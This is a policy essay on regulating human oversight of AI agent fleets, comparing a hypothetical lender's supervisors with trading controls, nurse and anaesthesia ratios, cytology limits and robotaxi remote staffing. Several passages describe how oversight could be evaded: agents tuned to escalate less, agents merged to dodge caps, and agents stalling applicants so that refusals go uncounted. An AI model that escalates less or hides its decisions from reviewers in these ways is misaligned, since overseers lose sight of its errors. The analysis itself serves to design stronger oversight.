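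According to ESMA, the rules on algorithmic trading apply if software has set an order's price, size or timing, even when a trader authorises the order before it goes out. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI treat human reviewers much the same way.

ESMA also interprets independence strictly. It does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of its traders, and it does not think an IT department has the powers to challenge them. By that standard, the lender's head of credit could not act as the independent monitor of agents that work for her own department.

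According to ESMA, trading with AI is not currently a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the Act's Article 14 doesn't apply to it. The trading rules are nevertheless much more specific than Article 14 about who must monitor trading, how quickly alerts must appear and who may override a limit.

### Limits where there is no price or size

Trading suits automatic limits unusually well because every order has a price and a size, software can add up the firm's positions at any moment, and an order at ten times the market price is almost certainly a mistake. Some of what agents do can be limited in the same way. The lender can cap the size of each loan and the total paid out in a day, and software can enforce both caps without evaluating the loans.

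A mortgage refusal has no comparable measure. A wrongful refusal looks the same as a justified one, and a refusal isn't more suspicious because the loan is larger. There is also no number that shows when an agent has given bad medical advice or sent a confidential document to the wrong person.

The lender can still limit how often its agents take a particular action, as a trading firm does with its execution throttle. The fleet normally refuses about 12 applicants in 15 minutes. Suppose the software pauses the fleet if refusals exceed 20 in that time, and a faulty update makes the agents refuse 30% of the applicants they would otherwise have accepted. The fleet would reach its 21st refusal after about seven minutes, with roughly 15 people wrongly refused. Without the throttle, over 1,000 people would be wrongly refused by the end of an eight-hour day. The throttle would also cause false alarms,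 about one every four working days if refusals are independent of one another.

A throttle cannot detect a small fault. If the agents wrongly refuse one applicant in 200, this adds two or three refusals an hour, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation. A fault that makes the agents refuse good applicants and accept an equal number of bad ones wouldn't change the refusal rate at all. The lender would find such errors only by reading a sample of files.

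The trading rules also depend on the firm knowing what it is measuring. ESMA warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The problem is greater for general-purpose agents, which may start using a tool or writing a kind of message that the lender never set a limit for.

### Halting a fleet safely

Cancelling an unexecuted order does relatively little harm, but suddenly withdrawing from a market can cause problems. EU rules therefore require trading firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to plan for outstanding orders and positions. Article 14 of the AI Act similarly requires that high-risk systems be able to halt in a safe state.

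For agents, a safe state can be hard to find. If the lender stops its fleet, it has up to 40 half-finished files and another 480 applications to handle every hour. After four hours, the backlog would be over 1,900 files, and some applicants could lose a house because they missed a deadline. In other settings, a halt could do harm immediately. For example, a hospital agent might have cancelled a patient's old appointment but not yet booked the new one. The supervisor will know that stopping can do harm, so she may hesitate, as Knight's staff did.

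The lender could make this decision easier by giving the supervisor options short of an immediate halt. It could hold every refusal for an hour before sending it. She could then block the unsent refusals, about 48 at any moment, much as a trading firm cancels unexecuted orders, while the agents kept working on other files. If the fault turned out to be serious, she could let each agent finish its current file but not start another. She would need an immediate halt only if a few more minutes of work would be dangerous, for instance if agents were sending bank statements to strangers.

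The lender also has to be able to use these controls by itself. ESMA says that a trading firm using an outside company's algorithms must be able to suspend them without that company's consent or help. If the lender could stop its agents only by telephoning the software company, a half-hour wait would be long enough for the agents to finish 240 files.

Finally, the lender should write down in advance what justifies each kind of stop. The supervisor could hold all refusals whenever the refusal rate doubled, without asking her manager or proving that anything was wrong. A false alarm would delay some letters, but if she waited for a diagnosis, the lender could send out hundreds of wrongful refusals.

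## Supervision ratios in healthcare and licensed professions

Neither FINRA nor the EU's trading rules limit how many brokers or algorithms one person may supervise. Healthcare law leaves such limits to the employer less often. Some rules cap how many patients or cases a professional may handle at once, others cap how many subordinates she may supervise, and a few cap how much work she may do in a day.

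### Caps on patients or cases at one time

California passed a law in 1999 requiring minimum nurse staffing in hospitals. The regulation that followed, *Nursing Service Staff* (2003), sets the maximum number of patients per licensed nurse for each type of unit.

| Unit or patient | Most patients per nurse |
| --- | --- |
| Critical trauma patient in the emergency department | 1 |
| Intensive care | 2 |
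| Step-down unit, for patients who need less than intensive care | 3 since 2008, 4 before |
| Emergency department, other patients | 4 (2 if they need critical care) |
| Medical or surgical ward | 5 since 2005, 6 before |
| Psychiatric unit | 6 |

The rules block most of the easy ways around these limits. The ratios apply at all times, and a hospital may not average them across a ward or a shift. If one nurse on a surgical ward has seven patients and her colleague has three, the hospital is in breach even though the average is five. Managers count toward the ratio only while they are caring for patients. Renaming a ward doesn't change its ratio. The hospital must also record each nurse's patients on every shift and keep the record for at least a year.

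The ratio is a minimum. A hospital must also assess how ill its patients are and how much clinical judgement their care takes, and add staff where the minimum isn't enough. State inspectors check both the ratio and the staffing plan based on this assessment, according to the California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022).

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme that mainly covers older people, limits anaesthesia in another way. An anaesthesiologist often directs several operations at once, while a nurse anaesthetist or another qualified person stays with each patient. Under the federal rule, in eCFR's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings* (1995), Medicare pays for this "medical direction" only if the doctor directs no more than four cases at a time and does seven things for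 each patient:

- examines the patient beforehand
- prescribes the anaesthesia plan
- personally takes part in the most demanding stages, including putting the patient under and waking them up where that applies
- makes sure that qualified people do whatever she doesn't do herself
- checks on the patient at frequent intervals
- stays physically present and available for emergencies
- provides the care the patient needs afterwards

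The supervising doctor must personally document this in the patient's record, including that she was present for the most demanding stages. The rule limits her caseload and defines what supervising a case involves. A doctor with three patients is under the cap, but she still breaks the rule if she is absent when one of them wakes up. Article 14 of the AI Act defines supervision only in general terms.

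Taking on more than four cases is legal under this rule, but Medicare then classifies the work as "medical supervision," according to *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from Noridian, a company that processes Medicare claims. The rule also affects patients without Medicare. *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012) explains that many hospitals don't tell their staff how a patient is insured, so they supervise everybody by Medicare's standard.

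A cap of four works only if the four patients don't all need the doctor at the same moment. Epstein and Dexter studied a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. For each minute of the day, they counted the patients at a critical point, such as going under anaesthesia, waking up or having dangerously low blood pressure. They calculated that with one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms, there would have been too few at some point on 35% of days, even if any of them could help in any room. Most of these shortfalls came before 8 a.m., because the hospital started the day's first operations at about the same time.

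Other anaesthesiologists disputed Epstein and Dexter's study. Abouleish and Stead replied that in practice a case sometimes waits until an anaesthesiologist is free. Cohen, Cohen and colleagues, from the American Society of Anesthesiologists, criticised the study's method. Epstein and Dexter had already said that the consequence might only be a delay, though two emergencies at once could endanger patients. If most cases can wait, patients are protected mainly by the doctor's power to delay an operation, and the ratio affects how often she has to use it.

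Epstein and Dexter also suggest staggering the first operations of the day, which leaves the ratio unchanged. They cite an earlier French simulation in which one extra anaesthesiologist with no assigned rooms greatly reduced the risk. Both measures address the busiest half-hour of the day, while a ratio sets the same limit all day.

### Caps on subordinates

Many US states limit how many technicians a pharmacist, or how many physician assistants a doctor, may supervise. The limits vary, and some states have raised or abolished them. A pharmacy can argue that a higher limit gives the pharmacist more time to talk to patients if the technicians are well trained. The opposing worry is that the pharmacist is still responsible for every prescription and has more to check with each extra technician.

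How many people one professional can supervise depends partly on how much those people can do alone. An anaesthesiologist may direct four nurse anaesthetists under Medicare's rule, but Epstein and Dexter note that accreditation rules allow her only two residents, doctors still in training. California similarly requires that licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, make up at most half of the nurses on most units, and it allows only registered nurses to care for critical trauma patients.

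These caps are simple to check, but they poorly measure the supervisor's workload. A pharmacist with two technicians who each prepare 200 prescriptions a day has 400 to check, while a pharmacist with three technicians who each prepare 100 has 300. A limit of two technicians would forbid the second arrangement even though its workload is lighter. Faster equipment makes the mismatch worse because it raises each technician's output without changing the number of technicians.

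### Caps on volume

A cytotechnologist examines cells under a microscope, for instance from a cervical smear, to find abnormal ones. US federal rules let each cytotechnologist examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, a limit that Roberson (2012) quotes in comments to a federal advisory committee. At that limit, an eight-hour day allows an average of nearly five minutes per slide. The limit falls to 50 slides for someone who screens for only four hours. It applies to each person's total across all laboratories.

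Most of the detail in the rules concerns limits below 100. The laboratory's technical supervisor must set a separate maximum for each screener, based on her performance, and reassess it at least every six months. To judge her performance, the laboratory compares her readings with the supervisor's and re-examines 10% of the cases she called negative, which might otherwise never get a second look.

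A cap on volume protects a reviewer's attention more directly than a cap on patients or technicians, because it limits how many things the reviewer has to judge. The lender's supervisor, who has 3,840 files a day, has no such cap.

Automation has made slides harder to count because some machines select the parts of a slide most likely to matter and show the screener only those. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, regulators and the profession agreed to count such a partial review as half a slide. If the screener sees something abnormal, she must also examine the whole slide, and it then counts as one and a half. A screener could review 200 slides a day if none needed a full examination, but each one that did would count three times as much toward her daily limit.

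Roberson objects that the limit of 100 predates automated screening and wants rules flexible enough for new technology. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, a consultant's submission to the same committee, says that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, though changing the number alone would not be enough. The Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) would set a stricter limit in New York of 80 gynaecological slides in a day of at least eight hours, or six minutes per slide.

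### What the evidence says about workload and harm

The best-known study of nurse workload, *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, 2002), appeared while California was deciding on its nurse staffing ratios. It combined a survey of 10,184 nurses with records of 232,342 surgical patients at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. Across hospitals, each additional patient per nurse, on average, was associated with 7% higher odds of a patient dying within 30 days, after adjusting for the patients' health and each hospital's size, teaching status and technology. About 2% of the patients died, so this comes to between one and two extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

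The study is large and carefully adjusted, but it compares different hospitals over the same period. A hospital that employs more nurses may also have better surgeons or newer equipment, and the researchers could adjust only for what they had measured. They also used one average staffing figure for each hospital, so they could not tell whether a patient who died had been on an understaffed ward. *Nurse staffing and inpatient hospital mortality* (2011) reports that critics made both complaints about such studies.

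Adding more studies of the same type doesn't remove these problems. *The association of registered nurse staffing levels and patient outcomes* (2007) pooled 28 studies and found lower mortality where there were more nurses, with the largest difference among surgical patients. But almost all of the 35 studies in a later review, described in *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, used cross-sectional data, and most compared whole hospitals.

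Queensland provides better evidence because it introduced ratios in some hospitals but not others. From 2016, selected hospitals had to have at least one nurse for every four patients on day shifts, according to India Med Today's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions*. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others, before the change and two years after it, using data on about 489,000 patients.

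| Change from 2016 to 2018 | Hospitals with ratios | Comparison hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds of death within 30 days | 11% lower | 7% higher, but not statistically significant |
| Odds of readmission within seven days | No change | 6% higher |

A reduction of one patient per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, about the same as in Pennsylvania.

Because each hospital is compared with its own past, lasting differences between hospitals can't explain the result, and anything that affected the whole state should show up in both groups. The study is therefore the only one of these that gives good support to a causal claim about ratios. It is still weaker than a randomised trial because the state selected the hospitals, it compared only two points in time, and something else may have improved at the selected hospitals over the same two years. The state's health department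 also helped fund the study and, according to Queensland Health's *Nurse-to-patient ratios*, had commissioned the research team to evaluate its own law.

*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022), the largest study for anaesthesia, used records from 23 US hospitals between 2010 and 2017 to calculate how many operations each patient's anaesthesiologist was covering at once. Matching similar patients, operations and hospitals left 578,815 patients. Of those whose anaesthesiologist covered more than one and up to two operations on average, 5.06% died or had a major complication, compared with 5.25% for two to three operations and 5.75% for three to four. The rate for three to four operations amounts to about seven more patients per 1,000 than in the one-to-two group.

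All the anaesthesiologists in this comparison were within Medicare's limit of four. If the extra cases caused the extra harm, a hospital can follow the rule and still expose patients to avoidable risk. But the researchers used existing records and did not assign the workloads, so they could not rule out other causes. Surgeons and recovery nurses, for example, are probably also stretched on days when anaesthesiologists are. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledges in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that others still need to replicate the finding.

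None of these studies found a number at which supervision suddenly becomes unsafe. The risk seems to rise gradually with each patient or operation, so the choice of a limit of four, five or six is partly political. Aiken and colleagues report that when California was deciding on a ratio for ordinary wards, interested groups proposed from three to ten patients per nurse.

### Objections and replies

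The most obvious objection is cost, since a hospital that must employ more nurses has less money for everything else. McHugh and colleagues calculated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved the Queensland hospitals more than twice what the extra nurses cost. This is a good answer for a public health system that pays for both the nurses and the readmissions, but a weaker one for a private hospital that earns money from each readmission.

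A related objection is that a required ratio doesn't help if there aren't enough nurses to meet it. A hospital may then be able to comply only by closing beds, and patients who can't get a bed are unlikely to be safer. California makes a small allowance for this. If an unpredictable healthcare emergency changes the number of patients on a unit, the hospital must show that it made prompt efforts to maintain the required staffing.

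Heavy workloads may cause some of the shortage, though. In the Pennsylvania survey, each additional patient per nurse was associated with 23% higher odds of burnout. Of the nurses who were burnt out and unhappy with their jobs, 43% intended to leave within a year, compared with 11% of those who were neither. Ratios could therefore keep some nurses in hospital work, but not quickly enough to help a hospital with an immediate staff shortage.

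Arguments about cost and shortages have been politically effective. The US federal government adopted minimum staffing levels for nursing homes in 2024 but repealed them in 2025, before they took effect. Operators had argued that they could neither find nor afford the staff. A numerical minimum makes it easy for inspectors to check compliance and for the industry to calculate the cost. States can still set their own minimums. California requires most nursing homes to provide at least 3.5 hours of direct care per patient per day, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Nursing Service*. Because this is a daily total, by itself it guarantees less than the hospital ratios do about how many staff are present at a given time, such as overnight.

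Most states have avoided fixed ratios in hospitals. *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes* reports that after California set ratios, twelve other states passed staffing laws that relied on committees or on disclosing staffing levels. It describes the research on staffing as inconclusive. A committee can adapt staffing to its own hospital's patients more readily than a state-wide ratio can. But a nurse with nine patients can more easily challenge her workload by citing a limit of five than by citing a committee's general policy.

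Critics also say that ratios ignore how ill each patient is. Five patients recovering from routine operations are much less work than five with complications. California addresses this by setting different ratios for different units and requiring extra staff for sicker patients. This meets most of the objection on paper, but the hospital designs the system for deciding who needs extra care, so the extra-staffing requirement is easier to weaken than the fixed ratios. The state tries to limit this by requiring an annual review of the system, in which at least half of the reviewers must be registered nurses who care for patients.

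Finally, a legal limit can become a target. A laboratory that would have given its screeners 70 slides a day may make 100 the norm because the law allows it. The federal rule expressly forbids using the maximum as a performance target, and the individual limits help to enforce that ban to some extent. Anaesthesia has no comparable safeguard. Medicare pays the doctor half the usual fee for each case she directs, so she earns twice as much by directing four similar cases as by performing one herself. This gives her a financial reason to work at the limit.

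Some employers set stricter ratios than the law requires. A table in *California Nurse-to-Patient Ratios*, published by the healthcare union UNAC/UHCP, appears to give four patients per nurse on medical and surgical wards at hospitals run by Kaiser, a large healthcare company. The state allows five. Unionized nurses can use the legal ratio as a starting point for bargaining, which is harder for staff without a union.

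### What makes a ratio enforceable

These caps can be enforced only if the things they limit can be counted, and an AI agent would be much harder to define than a patient or a slide. Even patients and slides, which are fairly easy to count, need definitions. California specifies that a nurse is "assigned" a patient when she is responsible for that patient's care, because otherwise a hospital could claim that she was only helping a colleague. The slide limit assumes that each slide holds one patient's specimen, and regulators had to start counting some slides as half when machines took over part of the screening.

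A cap is also meaningful only if the items it counts are similar enough. Where they aren't, regulators have grouped them, as California did with intensive care and surgical wards, or weighted them differently, as with partly automated slides. More groups make the cap fairer but give employers more opportunities to argue about which group a case belongs to.

A breach of a ratio has to be visible when it happens, preferably to the person it affects. In California, a nurse on a surgical ward who is given a sixth patient knows immediately that the hospital has broken the rule, and so does any inspector who counts. If the state allowed averages, she would need the whole month's figures to prove it. Records cover the hours when no inspector is there. Laboratories likewise have to log how many slides each person examined and how many hours they spent doing it, and an inspector can cite a laboratory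 for having no procedure for this, even if no one exceeded the limit.

Someone outside the organisation must be able to penalise breaches of a supervision ratio. California can fine a hospital $15,000 for its first breach of the nurse ratios and $30,000 for each later one, according to the California Hospital Association's *Psych Hospital Ratios Summary* (2025). A full-time nurse costs far more than $15,000 a year, so a hospital that expected to be caught once a year might save money by paying the fine. The fines deter breaches only if inspectors come often or nurses report them. Medicare instead enforces its rules through payment, so it can act against a doctor without closing anything.

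Licences help because professionals hold them as well as employers. A nurse or an anaesthesiologist who accepts an unsafe workload risks her right to practise, so she has a reason to refuse that her manager can't easily dismiss. The lender's supervisor needs no licence to oversee AI agents, and no professional body would support her if she refused an unsafe workload.

South Korea shows how little a ratio achieves without enforcement. Its law requires two nurses for every five patients. This ratio is easy to count and not very demanding by international standards, but only 63% of the country's larger hospitals complied in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*.

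## Caps on the number of agents per supervisor

China has tried capping how many driverless taxis one person may supervise. A driverless taxi is much like an AI agent in that it carries out a long task by itself and needs a person only when it gets stuck. Taxis are also much easier to count than agents because they have number plates, so if a cap on machines per person can work anywhere, it should work for them.

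### Remote staff for driverless taxis

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require a driver or safety officer on every autonomous bus and on taxis that are not fully autonomous. A fully autonomous taxi may run without one if the city government approves and the operator can ensure safety. The operator then needs at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. MLex's *Highly automated taxis should have safety person on board, Chinese regulator says* (2023) describes this as a maximum of three vehicles per person. Safety officers must know the routes and be able to take control in an emergency, and operators must retrain them whenever the driving software changes.

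China allows one person to supervise more vehicles as the vehicles become more capable, from one car per person to three. Article 14 of the AI Act instead calls for stronger oversight as autonomy increases. Both approaches make some sense, because a car that drives better needs less help but has nobody in the driver's seat when something goes wrong.

The guidelines don't specify whether off-duty officers count towards the ratio. An operator with 300 taxis running day and night could employ 100 officers in three equal shifts and claim to comply, although only about 33 would be at work at any time, each supervising about nine taxis. California's nurse ratios avoid this problem because they apply at all times.

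It is also unclear how firm the Chinese rule is. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had found no final version of the guidelines by October 2025. *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the country's regulation as fragmented, with a mandatory national safety standard still at the proposal stage in April 2026. It also cites an estimate of 500,000 Chinese robotaxis by 2030. At one officer for every three cars, that fleet would need about 167,000 officers on duty with all the cars running, so operators will have a strong reason to ask for a looser ratio.

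American companies already run at much higher ratios. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for 3,000 driverless cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, though the number in use per assistant is lower because some cars are always parked or charging. At China's ratio of three cars per person, 70 assistants could cover only 210 cars.

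A Chinese safety officer, however, has to be able to take over the vehicle, while Waymo's assistants only give advice and don't watch the cars. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a question to a shared pool of assistants, and one with the right certification answers. The car can use or reject the answer, and often it has solved the problem before the answer arrives. The exchange usually lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to the pool. No assistant is responsible for a particular set of 43 cars, so a limit on how many cars a firm may "assign" to one person couldn't be applied to this arrangement.

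The number of cars is also a poor measure of how busy these people are. Waymo provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week, or about 34 trips an hour for each assistant on duty. If every trip produced one 30-second question, an assistant would be busy for 17 minutes in the hour. Four questions per trip would take 68 minutes, so the assistant could not keep up. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how often such questions arise, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential.

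Some of the companies explained in their replies how they handle an overload. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, told Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. In a reply published in the same collection, the robotaxi company Zoox said it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they have too much to do, it brings in more staff, moves sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. This is in effect a cap on vehicles that varies with the workload, but Zoox sets it and nobody outside the company can check it.

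Remote assistants can give bad advice even when there are enough of them. Markey's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Assigning fewer cars to each assistant would have helped only if this one was overloaded, and the mistake could just as well have come from poor training or an unclear image.

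### California's rules without a ratio

San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), objected that California's 2025 draft rules for driverless vehicles set no ratio of staff to vehicles. It also found no limit in the draft on how many vehicles one remote driver could operate at once. The state adopted its final rules on 28 April 2026. Its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026), lists licensing, permit and training requirements for remote staff but mentions no ratio.

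California's rules distinguish a remote driver, who operates the vehicle, from a remote assistant, who advises it. After industry complained that the proposed requirements for both roles didn't match its standards, the state aligned both definitions with a standard from SAE, an engineering body, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). Definitions like these would decide whom a cap covered. For example, a limit on cars per remote driver would not affect Waymo, which says it has no remote drivers.

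A California rule affects staffing indirectly by requiring companies to respond to calls from police, firefighters and other first responders within 30 seconds. The rule sets no minimum number of employees, but a company with too few will leave some callers waiting too long. SFMTA asked the state to require monthly figures on how many calls companies answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, because the amended rules didn't provide for them. Without such figures, a regulator would learn of breaches mainly from first responders' complaints.

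Some people reject ratios altogether, including Teamsters California (2026), a union that represents many of the state's professional drivers. It maintains that "there's no substitute for a human driver behind the wheel", which in effect requires one person on board each vehicle. Senator Edward J. Markey has not gone that far, but his office says he is working on legislation to strictly limit how companies use remote operators.

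### Why a number is attractive

An inspector would struggle to prove that the lender's supervisor lacked the "necessary support" required by Article 26 of the AI Act. With a cap of 20 agents per person, the inspector could prove a violation by counting the supervisor's 40 agents. The supervisor could do the same on her first morning, before any applicant was harmed.

A cap would also counter the cost pressure to assign more agents to each supervisor. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB, cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey about a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the agent's variable running costs, and tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, accounted for 20 to 25%. These figures are second-hand and cover only one kind of agent,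 and Pan expects other kinds to differ.

If the estimate is roughly right, though, managers would look to save on supervisors first. A bank that doubled the number of agents per supervisor would cut those running costs by 35% or more, while halving the price of tokens would save at most 12.5%. A bank that wanted to supervise carefully would therefore have higher costs than its competitors. A legal cap would remove that disadvantage by making every bank bear the same cost.

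Researchers have not produced a number to put in such a law. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), applies the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can manage effectively, to AI agents. It says it is crucial to find out how many agents one expert can oversee before tiredness or mistakes become a problem, but gives no figure. The research on human organisations that it cites suggests there isn't a single one, because the best span depends on the goal, the field, how reliable the workers and overseers are, and how much an organisation will pay for fewer mistakes. This supports a limit for a particular job, such as assessing mortgages, but not one limit for agents in general.

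### What counts as one agent

Suppose the law capped the lender at 20 agents per supervisor. The lender could replace its 40 agents with 20 that work twice as fast. They would still close 480 files an hour, and the supervisor would still have six seconds for each. The lender could also put all 40 under a coordinating agent and claim to run only one.

Regulators could respond by counting every sub-agent, but agents can start these while they work. Richard and colleagues point out that sub-agents may join a system after it has passed certification, so the system in use is no longer the one that was tested. If a lending agent starts three sub-agents to read an applicant's documents and closes them a minute later, the lender could exceed the cap for just that minute, and nobody could detect this by visiting the office.

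Counting sub-agents toward the cap would also discourage some good designs. A lender might split one powerful agent into four narrow ones so that none can both read bank statements and send emails, or add an agent that only checks the others' work for mistakes. Both precautions would use up places under the cap that the lender could have given to agents that close files.

A regulator could cap the number of open files per supervisor instead of the number of agents. This works better because merging or splitting agents doesn't change how many applicants are waiting for a decision. The regulator would also need to limit how many files are finished per hour, since a fast agent could finish hundreds a day with only one open at a time.

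### Two fleets under the same cap

Even under an agreed definition of "agent", some agents need much more attention than others. In this example, each fleet has one supervisor, who spends three minutes on every escalation.

| | Fleet of 20 agents | Fleet of 200 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalations per agent per hour | 2 | 0.05 |
| Escalations per hour in total | 40 | 10 |
| Attention needed per hour | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |
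| Under a cap of 20 agents | Legal | Illegal |

The cap permits the smaller fleet, which needs more than twice the time one supervisor has, but forbids the larger one, which she could handle with time to spare. By the workload formula, a supervisor with 50 usable minutes an hour could oversee eight agents of the kind in the smaller fleet or 333 of the kind in the larger one, so no single cap could be right for both.

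The right number of agents per supervisor also changes over time. Waymo told Markey that its cars need help less often per mile than before, and that it expects to adjust its staffing as this continues. The robotaxi company Motional reported that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now, so a cap based on the work its remote staff did in 2022 would be out of date.

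The two-fleet example understates the case for caps, though, because it considers only how often agents ask for help, which may be quite different from how often they need it. Suppose the agents in both fleets close 12 files an hour and get one file in 200 wrong without noticing. The fleet of 20 then makes about one unnoticed error an hour, and the fleet of 200 makes 12. After handling her escalations, the supervisor of the larger fleet has 20 minutes left in the hour, enough to read six or seven of the other 2,390 files. She isn't overloaded, but ten times as many mistakes get past her as get past the supervisor of the smaller fleet.

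A cap on agents would at least limit how many mistakes could get through under one supervisor. I think this is the best argument for a cap, although limiting the number of decisions would do the same without requiring anyone to define an agent.

Caps can also make agents less likely to refer problems to a person. An agent that refers a file whenever its confidence falls below 90% will refer fewer files if the provider lowers the threshold to 70%. The provider can then advertise that one person can supervise 200 agents. Firms already have an incentive to reduce referrals, because each one takes staff time. Under a flat cap, a firm with cautious agents would have to hire more people well before it reached the limit, while a firm with overconfident agents could run as many as the cap allows and still appear to comply.

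### Four other ways to write the rule

A regulator could limit something other than the number of agents, or require the firm to justify a limit it sets itself. The table compares a cap on agents with four alternatives.

| Rule | Can a regulator check it? | Easiest way around it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on agents per supervisor | Only once the law defines an agent | Merge agents or speed them up | High for quiet fleets, low for busy ones |
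| Cap on reviews per hour | Yes, from logs | Escalate less, or put many files into one review | Grows with the number of reviews required |
| Minimum time per decision | Yes, from logs | Leave the file open and do something else | High, because easy files take as long as hard ones |
| Ratios that vary with risk | Partly, since somebody must also check the risk class | Describe the agent as less risky than it is | Falls mainly on serious uses |
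| Duty to document and justify staffing | Easy to demand, hard to judge | Write a plausible estimate | Low for firms that already measure their workload |

A cap on reviews per hour limits the work that tires the supervisor, as the limit on slides does for people who screen them for cancer. If each reviewer could decide at most 16 refusals an hour, the lender would need three people for the 48 refusals. The rule would need to count each applicant as a separate review, or the lender could present 20 refusals on one screen and log a single approval. It would also have to require a review of every refusal, because otherwise the lender could meet the cap by reviewing fewer.

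Even then, a determined lender could get around it. Its agents could stop refusing applicants and instead keep asking them for one more document until they gave up. Those applicants would not appear among the refusals, so the regulator would have to look at abandoned applications too.

A minimum time per decision is even easier to enforce, because software can lock the approval button for three minutes. But the lock can't make a reviewer read the file. A reviewer could open ten files at once and come back when all the buttons had unlocked, unless the software allowed only one file at a time. A minimum also wastes time on easy cases, such as an applicant who is 16 and can't legally take out the loan. The right minimum differs between jobs, since one minute might be far too short for a mortgage, while a Waymo car waiting at a blocked junction needs an answer in seconds.

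A regulator could instead set a minimum for each reviewer's median review time, so that at least half of her reviews must take that long. The reviewer could still deal with the 16-year-old in ten seconds, but she couldn't approve most of her files at that speed. An average would be a worse measure, because one file left open over lunch could offset dozens of six-second approvals.

Ratios that vary with risk would follow the Chinese model, in which a bus needs a person on board but fully autonomous taxis may share a supervisor. The task features that Tomašev and colleagues list would help define the risk classes. They include how serious a failure would be, how easy the result is to verify, and whether it can be undone. A regulator might allow five agents per person for mortgage decisions, 50 for collecting documents and any number for drafting letters that an employee will read before sending.

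An agent, unlike a bus, can change class from one step to the next, so its class would have to depend on the most serious thing it is able to do. Otherwise the lender would be tempted to class its agents as document collectors, because they spend most of their time on a file collecting documents and decide on the loan only at the end. Classing agents this way would also give firms a good reason to remove the power to refuse a loan from agents that don't need it.

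A duty to justify staffing would require the firm to write down how many cases reach reviewers in its busiest hour, how long a review takes, how many errors reviewers catch, and what happens when cases arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. This should take a well-run firm little extra work. Waymo, for example, already tracks requests for help by city, time of day and expected trips to plan its shifts. The duty would also fit existing European law, since the Platform Work Directive requires enough staff without setting a number.

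The weakness of this duty is that the firm knows far more than the regulator. A lender could report that a review takes 30 seconds, and an official who had never assessed a loan would find it hard to prove otherwise. The Markey inquiry shows that companies won't volunteer these figures, even to a senator. A staffing duty would therefore have to require firms to give the regulator these figures, in confidence if necessary, and the regulator would have to check them against the logs.

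### A number the firm can rebut

A fixed cap on machines makes most sense where the machines are easy to count, do similar work and may need someone to take over at once. Taxis with remote safety officers fit these conditions reasonably well, but office agents fit them poorly. A law that limited every supervisor to 20 office agents would mostly lead firms to build larger agents.

For the lender, I would combine the cap on reviews with the duty to justify. The regulator would presume that one person can properly decide no more than about 16 refusals an hour. A lender could exceed that rate if tests on its own reviewers showed that they still caught errors at the higher speed. Otherwise, it would have to hire more people or slow its agents down. Inspectors and supervisors would have a definite limit to cite, and a firm with better tools or simpler files could qualify for a different one.

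If a reviewer costs €40 an hour, the two extra people the lender needs would add €80 an hour, or about 17 cents per file at 480 files an hour. That is small compared with the value of a mortgage and hardly justifies leaving refusals unread. Oversight could still be the largest part of the agents' running costs, as McKinsey found at the bank, but that is partly because agents are so cheap.

The European Commission could try this without amending the AI Act. It already has to write guidelines on Article 26, and it could include the presumption there as an example of what "necessary support" means in consumer lending. The guidelines would not bind a court, but a lender that ignored the number would at least have to explain why.

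## Limits set in advance and automated monitors

A cap on reviews would require the lender to hire two more people. Under several recent proposals, people would do most of their judging before the agents act, by writing limits that software applies to every action. Other software would then check the agents' work and refer a few cases to a person. Trading firms already combine automatic limits with live monitoring, but a price cap is much easier to write down than a fair lending policy. It is also unclear whether writing a rule counts as overseeing a loan refusal made under it months later.

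### Anticipatory oversight

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a person who steps in on each action takes away the independence that made the agent worth using, while one who looks only at patterns across many actions finds some harms too late. They propose that the person also set the terms beforehand, in a document they call a normative agenda, and keep revising it.

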